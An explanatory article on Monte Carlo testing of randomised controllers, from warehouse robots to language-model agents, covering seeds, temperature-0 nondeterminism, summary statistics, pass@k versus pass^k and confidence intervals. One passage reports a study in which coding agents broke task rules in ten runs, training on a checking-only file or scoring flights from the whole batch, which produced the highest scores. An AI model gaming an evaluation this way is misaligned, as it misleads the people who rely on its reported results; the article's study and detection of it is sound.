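# Monte Carlo analysis of controllers that decide partly at random

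## What does it mean to test a controller that decides partly at random?

A controller is the part of a system that chooses actions, such as the software that steers a warehouse robot or an agent that uses a language model to answer customers and issue refunds. Many controllers choose partly at random, so the same controller can act differently in two situations that look identical. In Monte Carlo analysis, engineers run the controller many times, from one starting situation or a chosen range of them, and summarise the outcomes. They do this to find out what the controller usually does and how far they can trust that finding.

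Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that autonomous systems meet too wide a variety of situations for exhaustive testing to be the main way to verify them. One substitute they describe is running many simulated tests, which suits systems whose actions could do harm in the real world. Randomness inside the controller makes exhaustive testing harder still, because testing every situation once would not show everything the controller may do in each.

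### The randomised decision function

A decision function is the rule that maps a situation s to an action a. A deterministic controller always takes the same action in the same situation. A randomised decision function instead gives each available action a probability, written π(a|s) and read as "the probability of action a, given situation s". The probabilities for each situation add up to 1. A deterministic controller is the special case in which a single action has probability 1 in each situation.

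In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot meets an obstacle in an aisle. It goes around the obstacle with probability 0.62, waits with probability 0.30, reverses with probability 0.0799, and drives into it with probability 0.0001. These four probabilities fully specify π(a|s) for that situation.

Some designers want this kind of randomness. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, describes a software agent that travels between Linux machines and collects the names of logged-in users. A deterministic component first picks either a circular route or a jump to a machine drawn at random. Another component then keeps that choice with probability Pr1, forces the random jump with probability Pr2, or cancels the journey with probability Pr3, which ends the agent's execution. If the deterministic component picked the random jump, the agent jumps with probability Pr1 + Pr2, because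 keeping the choice and forcing the jump both lead there. Sanchis wanted any outside monitor or commander to have less control over the agent, but thought that random choice alone would make it chaotic.

The notation π(a|s) has a clear meaning only once the tester has settled what s includes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, counts as part of an agent's state the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and other memory, the available tools, and the condition of outside things such as databases and clocks. A tester who repeats only the user's message reproduces only part of that state. If the agent retrieves a different refund policy the second time, the model receives different inputs, which can explain a change in behaviour without any random draw.

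### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. The robot draws its action, a language model draws its next token (a word or piece of a word), and a route planner may generate candidate paths at random and keep the best one.

Other variation is unintended. Two processes on the robot can finish in either order, so a camera image sometimes arrives just before the decision and sometimes just after it. A tool can respond slowly, and the agent retries. A busy server can add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total.

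The rest of the variation between runs comes from outside the controller, from sources such as noisy sensors, people who step into the aisle, other robots, or a web page that somebody edited between two runs.

In a controller that acts repeatedly, a small difference from any of these can grow. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops. Each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next token, and each action an agent takes changes what it observes before the next action. In their example, a data agent writes a database query for records marked "active" in one run, and for records marked "active" or "pending" in another. The text of the two queries is almost the same, but they return different records, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on those records.

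### What a seed can fix

Computers usually make random numbers with a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a number called the seed and uses arithmetic to produce a sequence that behaves like random draws for practical purposes. The same seed gives the same sequence. Suppose the robot's decision uses one draw u between 0 and 1. The robot goes round the obstacle if u is below 0.62, waits if u is between 0.62 and 0.92, reverses if u is between 0.92 and 0.9999, and drives on if u is above 0.9999. A draw of 0.7301 then always makes the robot wait.

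A controller can be both random and repeatable because its random choices depend on the state of a random number generator, which can be fixed. Hydari and Iqbal write the same step in two ways. If the generator is left free, the output Y is a sample from a distribution, Y ~ D(P(·|S)), where S is the agent's state, P gives the model's probabilities and D is the procedure that selects from them. If the generator's state R is held fixed, along with the model, its context and the numerical environment, the output is a deterministic function, Y = D(P(·|S), R).

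The seed reproduces a run only if the controller uses the same draws in the same order. If a new version of the robot's software takes one extra draw at start-up, every later decision uses a different number, and the tester may mistake this for a change in behaviour. Using a separate generator for each source of randomness avoids most of this trouble. In a simulator, the tester can also seed the sensor noise and the movements of simulated people. The tester can't seed a real warehouse or a live website. For the website, the tester needs a snapshot or recorded responses.

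### Why temperature 0 can still vary

Language models deserve separate treatment, because they have a setting that seems to turn the randomness off. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy customer-support agent that can look up the order (scored 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the probabilities of these options are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5 the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 and that of denying the request falls to 0.001. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so implementations usually take the highest-scoring token at that setting, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so setting a seed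 has no effect on it.

The output can still differ from one run to the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt may yield different tokens when the server processes it alone and when it processes it in a batch with other prompts. Many people assume the output will be the same each time, and the paper lists evaluation set-ups and regression suites among the workflows that rely on this assumption.

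The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changes in order to the load on the server. The server groups requests from different users into batches, the batch size changes with the load, and the low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The paper disputes the popular explanation that the order changes because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish unpredictably, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same bits every time. *LLM-42* (2026) also attributes the variation to changing batch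 sizes, and traces how the small discrepancies spread through the layers of the model until they alter a token.

A discrepancy in the last digits is usually harmless, but when two tokens almost tie for the highest score, it can change which one is chosen, and all the text after that token may then differ. In He's test, 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. When he used routines whose sums do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. Changing the hardware can have the same effect as a change in load. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs changed with the type and number of GPUs as well as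 with the batch size, and that using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation in accuracy.

A tester who rents a model over the internet can't control the batch and usually can't control the hardware. It therefore makes sense to treat temperature 0 as a setting that reduces variation, and to still run the controller repeatedly.

### The Monte Carlo idea

Summerscales (2023), in *Hitting the Jackpot*, writes that Stanislaw Ulam conceived the Monte Carlo method at Los Alamos in 1946. John von Neumann, Robert Richtmyer and Nicholas Metropolis developed it, and its first use was to calculate the paths of neutrons for the hydrogen bomb. *The Monte Carlo Method* (Metropolis and Ulam, 1949), the paper that made it widely known, explains it with a form of solitaire in which skill plays no part. Calculating the chance of winning is hopeless, so it is more practical to play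 many games and use the share won as an estimate.

The law of large numbers justifies using the share of runs in which a controller takes an action to estimate the probability of that action. If the controller takes action a in k out of n independent runs from situation s, the share k/n approaches π(a|s) as n grows, though it need not be close for any particular n. Metropolis and Ulam wrote that the estimate stays within given limits "with great probability", not with certainty, and that the likely error was very difficult to work out precisely for the general processes they had in mind.

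For controllers the error is often easier to handle, because a run either fails or does not. Ray and Stengel (1993), in *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness*, proposed the probability of instability as a measure of how well a control system copes with a machine that differs from its design. The same two people had described the procedure earlier, in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems* (Ryan and Stengel, 1990). They took a flexible robot arm with 14 physical parameters and drew new values at random, within 2% of nominal for the arm's length and inertia and within 25% for the rest. For each draw they calculated whether the controlled arm was stable. None of the 50,000 draws gave an unstable arm, though in 1.47% the arm's motion had a frequency or damping outside the range they had specified. They also simulated 500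 complete movements, which takes more computation, and in 18.4% the tip of the arm strayed outside the limits they had set for an acceptable response. Because each result was a yes or a no, they could use standard binomial formulas to calculate a margin of error for each percentage.

The controller in that study was deterministic. All the randomness came from the arm, so the same draw of parameters would have given the same result again. With a randomised controller, some of the draws happen inside the decision function, but the tester counts outcomes in the same way.

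Some control engineers objected to judging a controller by how often it fails, because this tolerates some failures. The older, worst-case approach sets bounds on what may vary and checks whether any case within them breaks the requirement. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2018) reply in *Sample Reuse Techniques of Randomized Algorithms for Control under Uncertainty* that the bounds are themselves uncertain and may leave out cases that occur, so a controller that passes the worst-case test can carry more risk than one that handles only most of the bounded cases. This is a fair answer to the claim that worst-case design is always safer, but it is less reassuring when the few tolerated failures injure someone.

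### Controllers that run simulations of their own

Some controllers use Monte Carlo methods to make decisions, which is different from using Monte Carlo methods to test those controllers. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning* (2021) describes self-adaptive systems that simulate each available option many times while they operate. A network, for example, can estimate how many data packets it would lose under each configuration and adopt the one with the lowest estimated loss.

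For a tester, those internal simulations are part of the controller. They add deliberate randomness, since a finite number of them can rank two similar options differently on two occasions. They also run on the controller's own model of the network, which may be wrong. A test run in which the controller performs 500 internal simulations before it acts still counts as one run. Adding internal simulations would make the controller's choice steadier, but the tester needs more complete runs to get a more precise estimate.

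### The steps of a study

1. State the question, including the outcome that counts, the conditions, and the unit of exposure. Leahy and colleagues offer a safety requirement that has all of these: fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight, on major highways. For the robot, the question might be what share of encounters with a stationary obstacle in an empty aisle end in each of the four actions.

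2. Freeze the version. The software, the model, the prompts, the tools and settings such as temperature have to stay the same throughout, or the results mix two controllers. With a rented model this may be beyond the tester's power, because the provider can update it.

3. Choose the situations. One situation, repeated, yields π(a|s) for that situation alone. A range of situations yields an average, weighted by how often each one appears in the test. *MCPA* (2019), which applies Monte Carlo analysis to ordinary programs, makes the necessary assumption explicit: the test runs must come from the same distribution as the runs about which the tester wants to draw a conclusion.

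4. Fix or vary each source of randomness, according to the question. Fixed seeds and replayed surroundings are good for diagnosis, for instance to learn whether a new prompt changed an agent's behaviour, or to reconstruct an incident. They are a poor guide to behaviour in use, because a study cannot measure variation that the tester has removed.

5. Run the controller independently each time.

6. Record every outcome, crashes and timeouts included. For software agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend a log of the whole course of the run, with each tool call, result and retry, since the final answer often hides the point at which two runs parted. The tester also has to decide what counts as a different outcome. Two refund emails with different wording may well be the same outcome, while a refund and an escalation are not.

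7. Summarise, and keep the raw record so that other people can compute a different summary from it.

Step 5 is the one that goes wrong without anybody noticing. Runs are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities in another. A robot that stores a map of the aisle after each encounter breaks this condition, as does an agent that leaves notes in its memory or changes a database it will consult in later runs. The tester has to reset all of these between runs. Reusing a seed can also break independence, because a thousand runs with the same seed are identical if everything else is equal. This can happen by accident when many processes start in parallel and each uses the software's default seed. Testers usually give every run its own seed and record it. Each run can then be repeated, provided the seed controls everything that varies, and the full set of runs still shows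 the variation.

### What 1,000 runs of the warehouse robot record

Suppose a tester follows these steps with the robot for 1,000 independent encounters with the same obstacle. The last column shows one record that could easily result.

| Action | Probability π(a\|s) | Average count in 1,000 runs | One possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the obstacle | 0.62 | 620 | 627 |
| Waits | 0.30 | 300 | 291 |
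| Reverses | 0.0799 | 79.9 | 82 |
| Drives on into it | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |

The tester sees only the last column, and has to work back from it to the probabilities.

The robot's most common action is to go round, but it does something else in more than a third of encounters. If the tester had recorded seconds of delay instead of actions, few runs might have had a delay close to the average.

Another 1,000 runs might well give 608 or 633 in the first row, so the tester needs to know how much the count varies from one set of runs to the next before reporting a figure or comparing two robots.

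Such studies can also miss rare failures. About nine in ten would record no collision, although a fleet that met 5,000 of these obstacles a day would hit one every two days on average.

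## Which summary of many runs describes the controller's usual behaviour?

A controller's main tendency is its usual behaviour according to a stated summary, and different summaries of the same runs can give different answers. For outcomes that fall into categories, such as "waits" or "goes round", the share of runs in each category is usually the best summary. For quantities, such as seconds of delay, the median and a few quantiles tend to describe ordinary runs better than the mean. A single figure for many different situations can mislead, so the tester should summarise each kind of situation separately before combining the results.

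### Six summaries of the robot's delay

Suppose that the warehouse robot loses 4 seconds when it goes round the obstacle, 30 seconds when it waits, and 60 seconds when it reverses and takes another aisle. A collision stops it for an hour, or 3,600 seconds. With the probabilities given earlier, the mean delay is

0.62 × 4 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.0799 × 60 + 0.0001 × 3,600 = 16.6 seconds.

No run has a delay near the mean of 16.6 seconds. The mean is still needed to calculate the total delay, which is about 23 hours a day for a fleet that meets 5,000 of these obstacles daily. But someone who watches the robot will mostly see delays of 4 seconds, which is both the median (the middle value in sorted order) and the most frequent value.

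The same is true of costs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that three runs of one coding agent on the same job with the same settings cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. The median is $0.47, but a team budgeting for a hundred runs needs an estimate of the mean, which is $0.60 for these three.

The standard deviation measures how widely the runs are spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so extreme runs weigh heavily. For the robot's delay it is 39.8 seconds, but without collisions it would be 17.4 seconds. Collisions have this effect even though they occur only once in 10,000 encounters and add only about a third of a second to the mean. The tester who recorded 1,000 encounters and no collision would calculate 17.5 seconds, and could not tell from those runs that the true figure is more than twice as large.

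A quantile is the value that a given share of runs does not exceed. The robot's 90th percentile is 30 seconds and its 95th is 60. The hour-long stop appears only beyond the 99.99th percentile, so even a cautious tester who reports the 99th percentile will leave it out.

Entropy applies to categories and measures how evenly the probability is spread over them:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

Entropy is 0 when the controller always takes the same action, and 2 bits when it chooses among four actions with equal probability. The robot's entropy is 1.24 bits. Entropy depends only on the actions' probabilities, not on what the actions are, so it would still be 1.24 bits if the robot drove into the obstacle with probability 0.62 and went round it with probability 0.0001.

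| Summary | Robot's value | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.6 s | The total over many runs | Whether any run comes close to it |
| Median | 4 s | The middle of the sorted runs | How far away the other runs lie |
| Most frequent outcome | Goes round, 4 s | The likeliest single result | How often anything else happens |
| Standard deviation | 39.8 s | The spread around the mean | The direction and shape of the spread |
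| 95th percentile | 60 s | The limit that 19 runs in 20 respect | How bad the remaining runs are |
| Entropy | 1.24 bits | How predictable the action is | Which actions are the likely ones |

### When the average run never happens

A mean path can make no sense at all, which is a worse problem than a mean delay that no run shows. For example, a vehicle approaches an obstacle 2 metres wide. In half its runs it swerves left and passes 2 metres from the obstacle's centre, and in the other half it does the same on the right. If the tester records left as −2 and right as +2, the average position is 0, so the average path goes straight into the obstacle even though the vehicle never touched it.

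The median is no more reliable here. With 500 runs on each side, it is usually calculated as the midpoint between the two central values, which is again 0. If one run had gone left instead of right, the median would jump to −2.

Adding the standard deviation, which is 2 metres for this vehicle, doesn't help either. A second vehicle, whose position follows a bell curve around the obstacle's centre, can have the same mean and standard deviation but would drive into the obstacle in about 38% of its runs, even ignoring its own width.

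A plot of the 1,000 positions shows the two clusters. The tester can then report that the vehicle passes on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half, and give the average position for each side.

### The leader depends on the categories

Reporting the share of runs in each category avoids this trouble, but the result depends on how the categories are chosen. The warehouse robot goes round with probability 0.62 and waits with probability 0.30, so going round is clearly its most common action. If the tester also records the side on which the robot passes, going round splits into left and right, each with probability 0.31, which is almost level with waiting. In 1,000 runs, any of the three could easily come first by chance.

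The most common category depends on how the tester groups the actions. If the tester keeps left and right separate but combines waiting and reversing into "does not pass the obstacle", that category is the most common, at 0.38. The robot behaves the same way in all three reports, but one reader learns that it usually goes round, another that it has no usual action, and a third that its most common response is to hold back.

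Entropy also depends on how outcomes are categorised. Splitting "goes round" into two equally likely categories raises the robot's entropy from 1.24 to 1.86 bits, although the robot is no less predictable.

The tester should group outcomes by their consequences. Left and right can share a category if both sides of the aisle are empty, but not if there is a walkway on the left. The tester should choose the categories before seeing the counts, because afterwards it is too easy to find a grouping that makes the robot's usual behaviour look reassuring. It only makes sense to ask how likely it is that the most frequent category in the runs is also the most probable one after the categories are fixed.

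### Pooling different situations

A similar problem arises when the tester combines runs from different situations. The following counts are for a second hypothetical robot, which meets either a pallet or a crouching person.

| Situation | Runs | Waits | Goes round | Most frequent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet in the aisle | 900 | 720 | 180 | Waits (80%) |
| Person crouching in the aisle | 100 | 30 | 70 | Goes round (70%) |
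| Both together | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | Waits (75%) |

The robot usually does not wait beside a person, where waiting matters most, even though it waits in most of the pooled runs. Only a tenth of the runs include a person, so those runs hardly affect the pooled share. If the tester had run each situation 500 times, the pooled share for waiting would have been 55%, with no change in the robot.

GOAC, the Goal Oriented Autonomous Controller, is a controller for planetary rovers developed for the European Space Agency. According to ISTC-CNR's *GOAC*, it plans on board and dispatches the planned activities deterministically. Differences between its runs therefore probably come more from timing and the surroundings than from any random choice of action. In *Defining metrics for autonomous controllers assessment*, Muñoz, Cesta and colleagues object that tests of such controllers usually leave out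 the average behaviour, and its bounds, over repeated runs of one scenario. They therefore ran a planetary exploration scenario many times with GOAC and analysed statistically how its measurements varied.

Muñoz Martínez (2016), in *Characterizing and Evaluating Autonomous Controllers*, compared GOAC with his own controller, MOBAR. Both steered a simulated wheeled robot that had to photograph two places and transmit the pictures. Each controller ran ten times in each of three scenarios. In the first, nothing went wrong; in the second, a request for another picture arrived partway through; and in the third, the camera mount failed to move properly. A global score, out of 10, combined measures of planning and execution, such as how well the plan predicted the duration and how quickly the controller reacted to a new goal.

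| Scenario, ten runs each | GOAC's average score | MOBAR's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 7.86 | 5.62 |
| New picture requested | 8.11 | 5.64 |
| Camera mount fails | 0.0 | 5.61 |
| All 30 runs | 5.33 | 5.62 |

GOAC's overall average of 5.33 is far from its score in any of the three scenarios. It did well in two and halted in the third because the state of the camera mount no longer matched its plan. MOBAR replaced its plan in that scenario and finished.

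MOBAR leads on the overall averages, although GOAC was well ahead in two of the three scenarios. MOBAR's lead depends on giving the scenario with the failed camera mount a third of the weight. If the other two scenarios share the remaining weight equally, GOAC leads whenever the mount fails in fewer than about 30% of missions. A mission planner would hope for a much lower failure rate, but might still prefer MOBAR because a rover that halts on Mars may be lost. The planner can make that decision from the three separate rows.

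Muñoz Martínez gives averages for this comparison but no bounds. He also describes one run of each controller with a new picture request. GOAC finished in 196 seconds, compared with an average of 201.6 over ten runs, and MOBAR finished in 149 seconds, compared with an average of 148.6. Times may therefore have varied little within a scenario, but one run of each controller is weak evidence.

### Summarising whole paths

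Final outcomes and single positions leave out the path that led to them. To summarise complete paths, a tester can group similar ones and count the runs in each group. This requires a measure of distance between two paths. For vehicles, a simple choice is the average gap between the vehicle's positions at the same times in the two runs.

Suppose one run has sideways positions of 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0 metres at five moments, and a second has 0, −1.2, −2.1, −0.9 and 0. The gaps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the average distance between the runs is 0.08 metres. A swerve of the same size to the right, with positions 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, is 1.6 metres from the first run on average. If the tester groups runs whose average distance is within half a metre, the two left swerves form one group and the right swerve goes in another.

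The tester can then represent each group by the run with the smallest total distance to the others in the group. Unlike an averaged path, this is a path the vehicle actually drove. Testers also draw bands that contain, say, 90% of the positions at each moment. Such a band contains at most 90% of the complete paths, and usually fewer, because a run can leave the band briefly and return.

The path of a software agent is its sequence of steps, such as tool calls. One common distance between two paths is the number of steps the tester must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. By this measure, an agent that looks up an order, checks the refund policy and pays the refund is only one step away from an agent that looks up the order and pays without checking the policy. A tester who cares about the policy check has to make it a separate category, because the distance counts a missing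 check the same as any other missing step.

### One success in k attempts, or k successes

For software agents, testers often record only success or failure, and then ask what happens over several attempts. Two measures with nearly identical names answer opposite questions. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The measure pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

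pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds nine times in ten and k is 8, the probability of at least one success in eight independent runs is 0.99999999. The probability that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can test eight proposed repairs and throw away the bad ones. For a company whose agent issues refunds, pass^8 is closer to what matters, because the money is already gone by the time anyone finds a mistake.

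Sun and Hansen (2026), in *BC-Bench*, chose pass^k for a test of coding agents on Microsoft's business software. They left out pass@k on the grounds that engineers care more about an agent that works when asked than about one success among many retries. Their test has 101 bug-fixing tasks, and each agent attempted every task five times. To estimate pass^k for a task with n runs and c successes, they used the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

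pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, which gives 0.6. Sun and Hansen then averaged over the tasks with k = 5, so a task counted only if all five runs succeeded.

With the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, the agent Claude Code solved 68.5% of tasks on average and GitHub Copilot solved 65.1%. On pass^5, Copilot scored higher, with 50.5% to Claude Code's 49.5%. Neither gap is firm evidence that one agent is better. The pass^5 gap is one task out of 101, and Sun and Hansen's test of the difference in success rates gave a p-value of 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

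The gap between the two measures is more informative. If every task had the same 68.5% chance of success, Claude Code would have solved only 0.685⁵, or about 15%, of tasks in all five runs. It solved about half. The agent therefore solves some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Because success rates can vary this much between tasks, an average success rate of 0.9 is not enough to calculate pass^8. It is 0.43 if every task has that success rate, but 0.9 if nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails.

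When a run produced no submission, because it never finished or the infrastructure broke down, Sun and Hansen repeated it until it did. This keeps faults in the test equipment out of the results, but it also removes any run in which the agent itself got stuck, which a user would experience as a failure. Their pass^5 may therefore be somewhat higher than the consistency a user would see.

### What 312 coding runs looked like

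Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task many more times. They told coding agents to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, then scored each improved program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the original program scored 0.7148. In the main comparison, three agents each worked with two language models. Each of these six pairings ran 52 times under fixed settings, for a total of 312 runs.

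The average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, so repeating an unchanged run could move the score by as much as replacing the weakest pairing with the strongest. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker pairing had the better average in 28 to 44% of all possible draws.

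Those figures leave out ten runs that broke the rules of the task. In five of them, the agent trained its program on a file that it was allowed to use only for checking progress. In the other five, the program calculated some of its inputs from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, so its prediction for one flight depended on the others. The ten runs included the seven highest-scoring of all 312, and leaving them out lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

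This was not visible in the spread between the averages, which was 0.0098 with the ten runs and 0.0095 without them. The typical standard deviation changed more, falling from 0.0133 to 0.0107 when they were removed, but a tester who saw only 0.0133 would have had no reason to suspect cheating. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how every delivered program used its data and reading each suspicious case.

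Counting the runs that broke the rules also changed the order of the pairings, though not the spread between them. The agent Hermes, working with the model GLM-5.3 Flash, broke the rules in 5 of its 52 runs. Counting those runs raises its average score from 0.7379 to 0.7427 and moves it from fifth place to third. The top two pairings also swap places. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so neither order is very reliable. Still, a team choosing by average score would have rewarded some of the rule-breaking, and a team that kept the single best program would have chosen one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise rejecting such runs before ranking the rest.

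In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean for comparing methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The analyst drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. When there are only a few training runs, this prevents one freak result from deciding the comparison. Here, though, it would have removed the seven highest scores without anyone learning why they were so high.

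When a machine can hurt people, leaving out the lowest quarter of runs matters more than leaving out the highest. A vehicle that crashes in one run out of five can have the same interquartile mean as one that never crashes. The warehouse robot's interquartile mean delay is 10.8 seconds, but this figure excludes every run in which the robot reversed or hit the obstacle.

The average improvement in the coding study also depended on the year of the flights. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the million unseen flights were from 2006 too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka later applied the programs from 446 rule-abiding runs, including some with a larger model, to a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the starting program fell by about two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. None of the 446 programs had scored below the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33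 did on the 2007 flights.

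## How precise are the rates and averages, and how many runs do they need?

The margin of error for a rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent runs. A thousand runs of the warehouse robot give the share of encounters in which it goes round the obstacle to within about 3 percentage points. Getting within 1 point takes about nine thousand runs. These figures apply to repeated runs of one situation. For a controller's behavior across many situations, the number of different situations often limits precision more than the number of runs.

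### The standard error of a rate

Suppose the tester records a 1 each time the robot goes round the obstacle and a 0 each time it does anything else. The average of these numbers is the observed share. If the true probability is p, a run lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance of one run (its average squared distance from the mean) is therefore

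p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent runs add up, so the total over n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true probability:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the robot goes round in 620 of 1,000 encounters. The tester does not know the true probability p, so she uses the observed 0.62 in its place and gets a standard error of 0.0153. With this many runs, the observed share closely follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.62 ± 0.03, or about 59% to 65%.

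The 95% describes the method, not this one interval. If many testers each ran the robot 1,000 times and did the same calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The margin is 1.5 percentage points with 4,000 encounters and 0.75 with 16,000.

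### Averages of delays and costs

For a quantity such as delay, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across the n runs. In the record of 1,000 encounters without a collision, the mean delay was 16.2 seconds and the standard deviation was 17.5, so the interval runs from 15.1 to 17.2 seconds and contains the true mean of 16.6.

This was partly luck. If one of the 82 reversals in that record had been a collision, with its hour-long stop, the mean would have been 19.7 seconds and the interval 12.6 to 26.8, more than six times its actual width. The bell curve is a good approximation for a mean only when the runs include enough of the extreme outcomes.

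Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that no method can guarantee an interval for a mean when the outcome has no known limits. When the limits are known, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It puts a band around the observed share of runs at or below each value, and the interval runs from the lowest to the highest mean that fits within the band. If the robot's delay must lie between 0 and 3,600 seconds, the 1,000 runs without a collision give an interval from about 14 to 171 seconds. The upper end allows for hour-long stops in 4% of encounters, far more than these runs make plausible. Reporting the collision rate separately and averaging the other delays would be more useful for this robot.

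### Three intervals for a rate

The calculation for the 620 encounters used the normal, or Wald, interval, which uses the standard error at the observed share and extends equally far above and below that share. Two common alternatives calculate the interval differently from the same data.

The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that p rather than from the observed share. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which a count at least as low as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%.

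| 95% interval | 620 of 1,000 runs | 19 of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.0% to 65.0% | 85.4% to 104.6% |
| Wilson | 59.0% to 65.0% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 58.9% to 65.0% | 75.1% to 99.9% |

With 620 of 1,000, the three methods give practically the same interval. With 19 of 20, the normal interval extends above 100%, and its lower end is about 10 percentage points higher than those of the other two. The normal interval fails when there are few runs or when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and it has zero width if all the runs have the same outcome.

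For 20 runs, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that nominal 95% normal intervals contain the true rate only 85.1% of the time, averaged over all possible rates, and almost never when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in every run in about 36% of 20-run studies. The normal interval is then exactly 100%, with no width, and misses the true rate. It also misses in the few studies with unusually many failures, so it contains the true rate in only about 64% of studies.

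Statisticians disagree about whether to use Clopper–Pearson or Wilson instead. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes Clopper–Pearson as the "gold standard" to many, but overly conservative unless n is large, and Wilson as a compromise. Budde and colleagues accept only methods whose coverage reaches the stated level for every possible p. Wilson reaches it on average but falls short for some values of p, so they reject it and recommend Clopper–Pearson. The choice depends on what the interval is for. Slightly low coverage at some rates does little harm in a progress report, but someone certifying a machine doesn't know whether its true rate is one where Wilson's coverage falls short.

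### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Turning the normal interval round gives the number of runs for a desired margin ε:

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/ε²

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a tester who knows nothing about the rate uses that value. For a margin of 1 percentage point, she needs about 9,600 runs. If she knows the rate is near 0.95, about 1,800 are enough.

Hoeffding's bound guarantees the margin without the bell curve. For yes-or-no outcomes Okamoto proved it earlier, so some of the literature uses his name. The probability that the observed share misses the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever p is. Setting this equal to the permitted error probability δ and solving for n gives

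n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Hoeffding's bound requires about 18,400 runs for a margin of 1 point at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). This is nearly twice the 9,600 from the normal approximation, even though 9,600 already assumes the worst value of p. After 9,600 runs at p = 0.5, the probability of an error of more than 1 point is about 5%, but Hoeffding's bound only guarantees that it is below about 29%. The bound is loose because it holds for every p and every n, and even for averages of any outcome between 0 and 1.

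For a simple rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a guarantee without the looseness of Hoeffding's. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. In the worst case, about 9,700 runs are enough for a Clopper–Pearson margin of 1 percentage point. Budde and colleagues found that many software tools still use the Okamoto bound, and criticise them for running far more simulations than they need.

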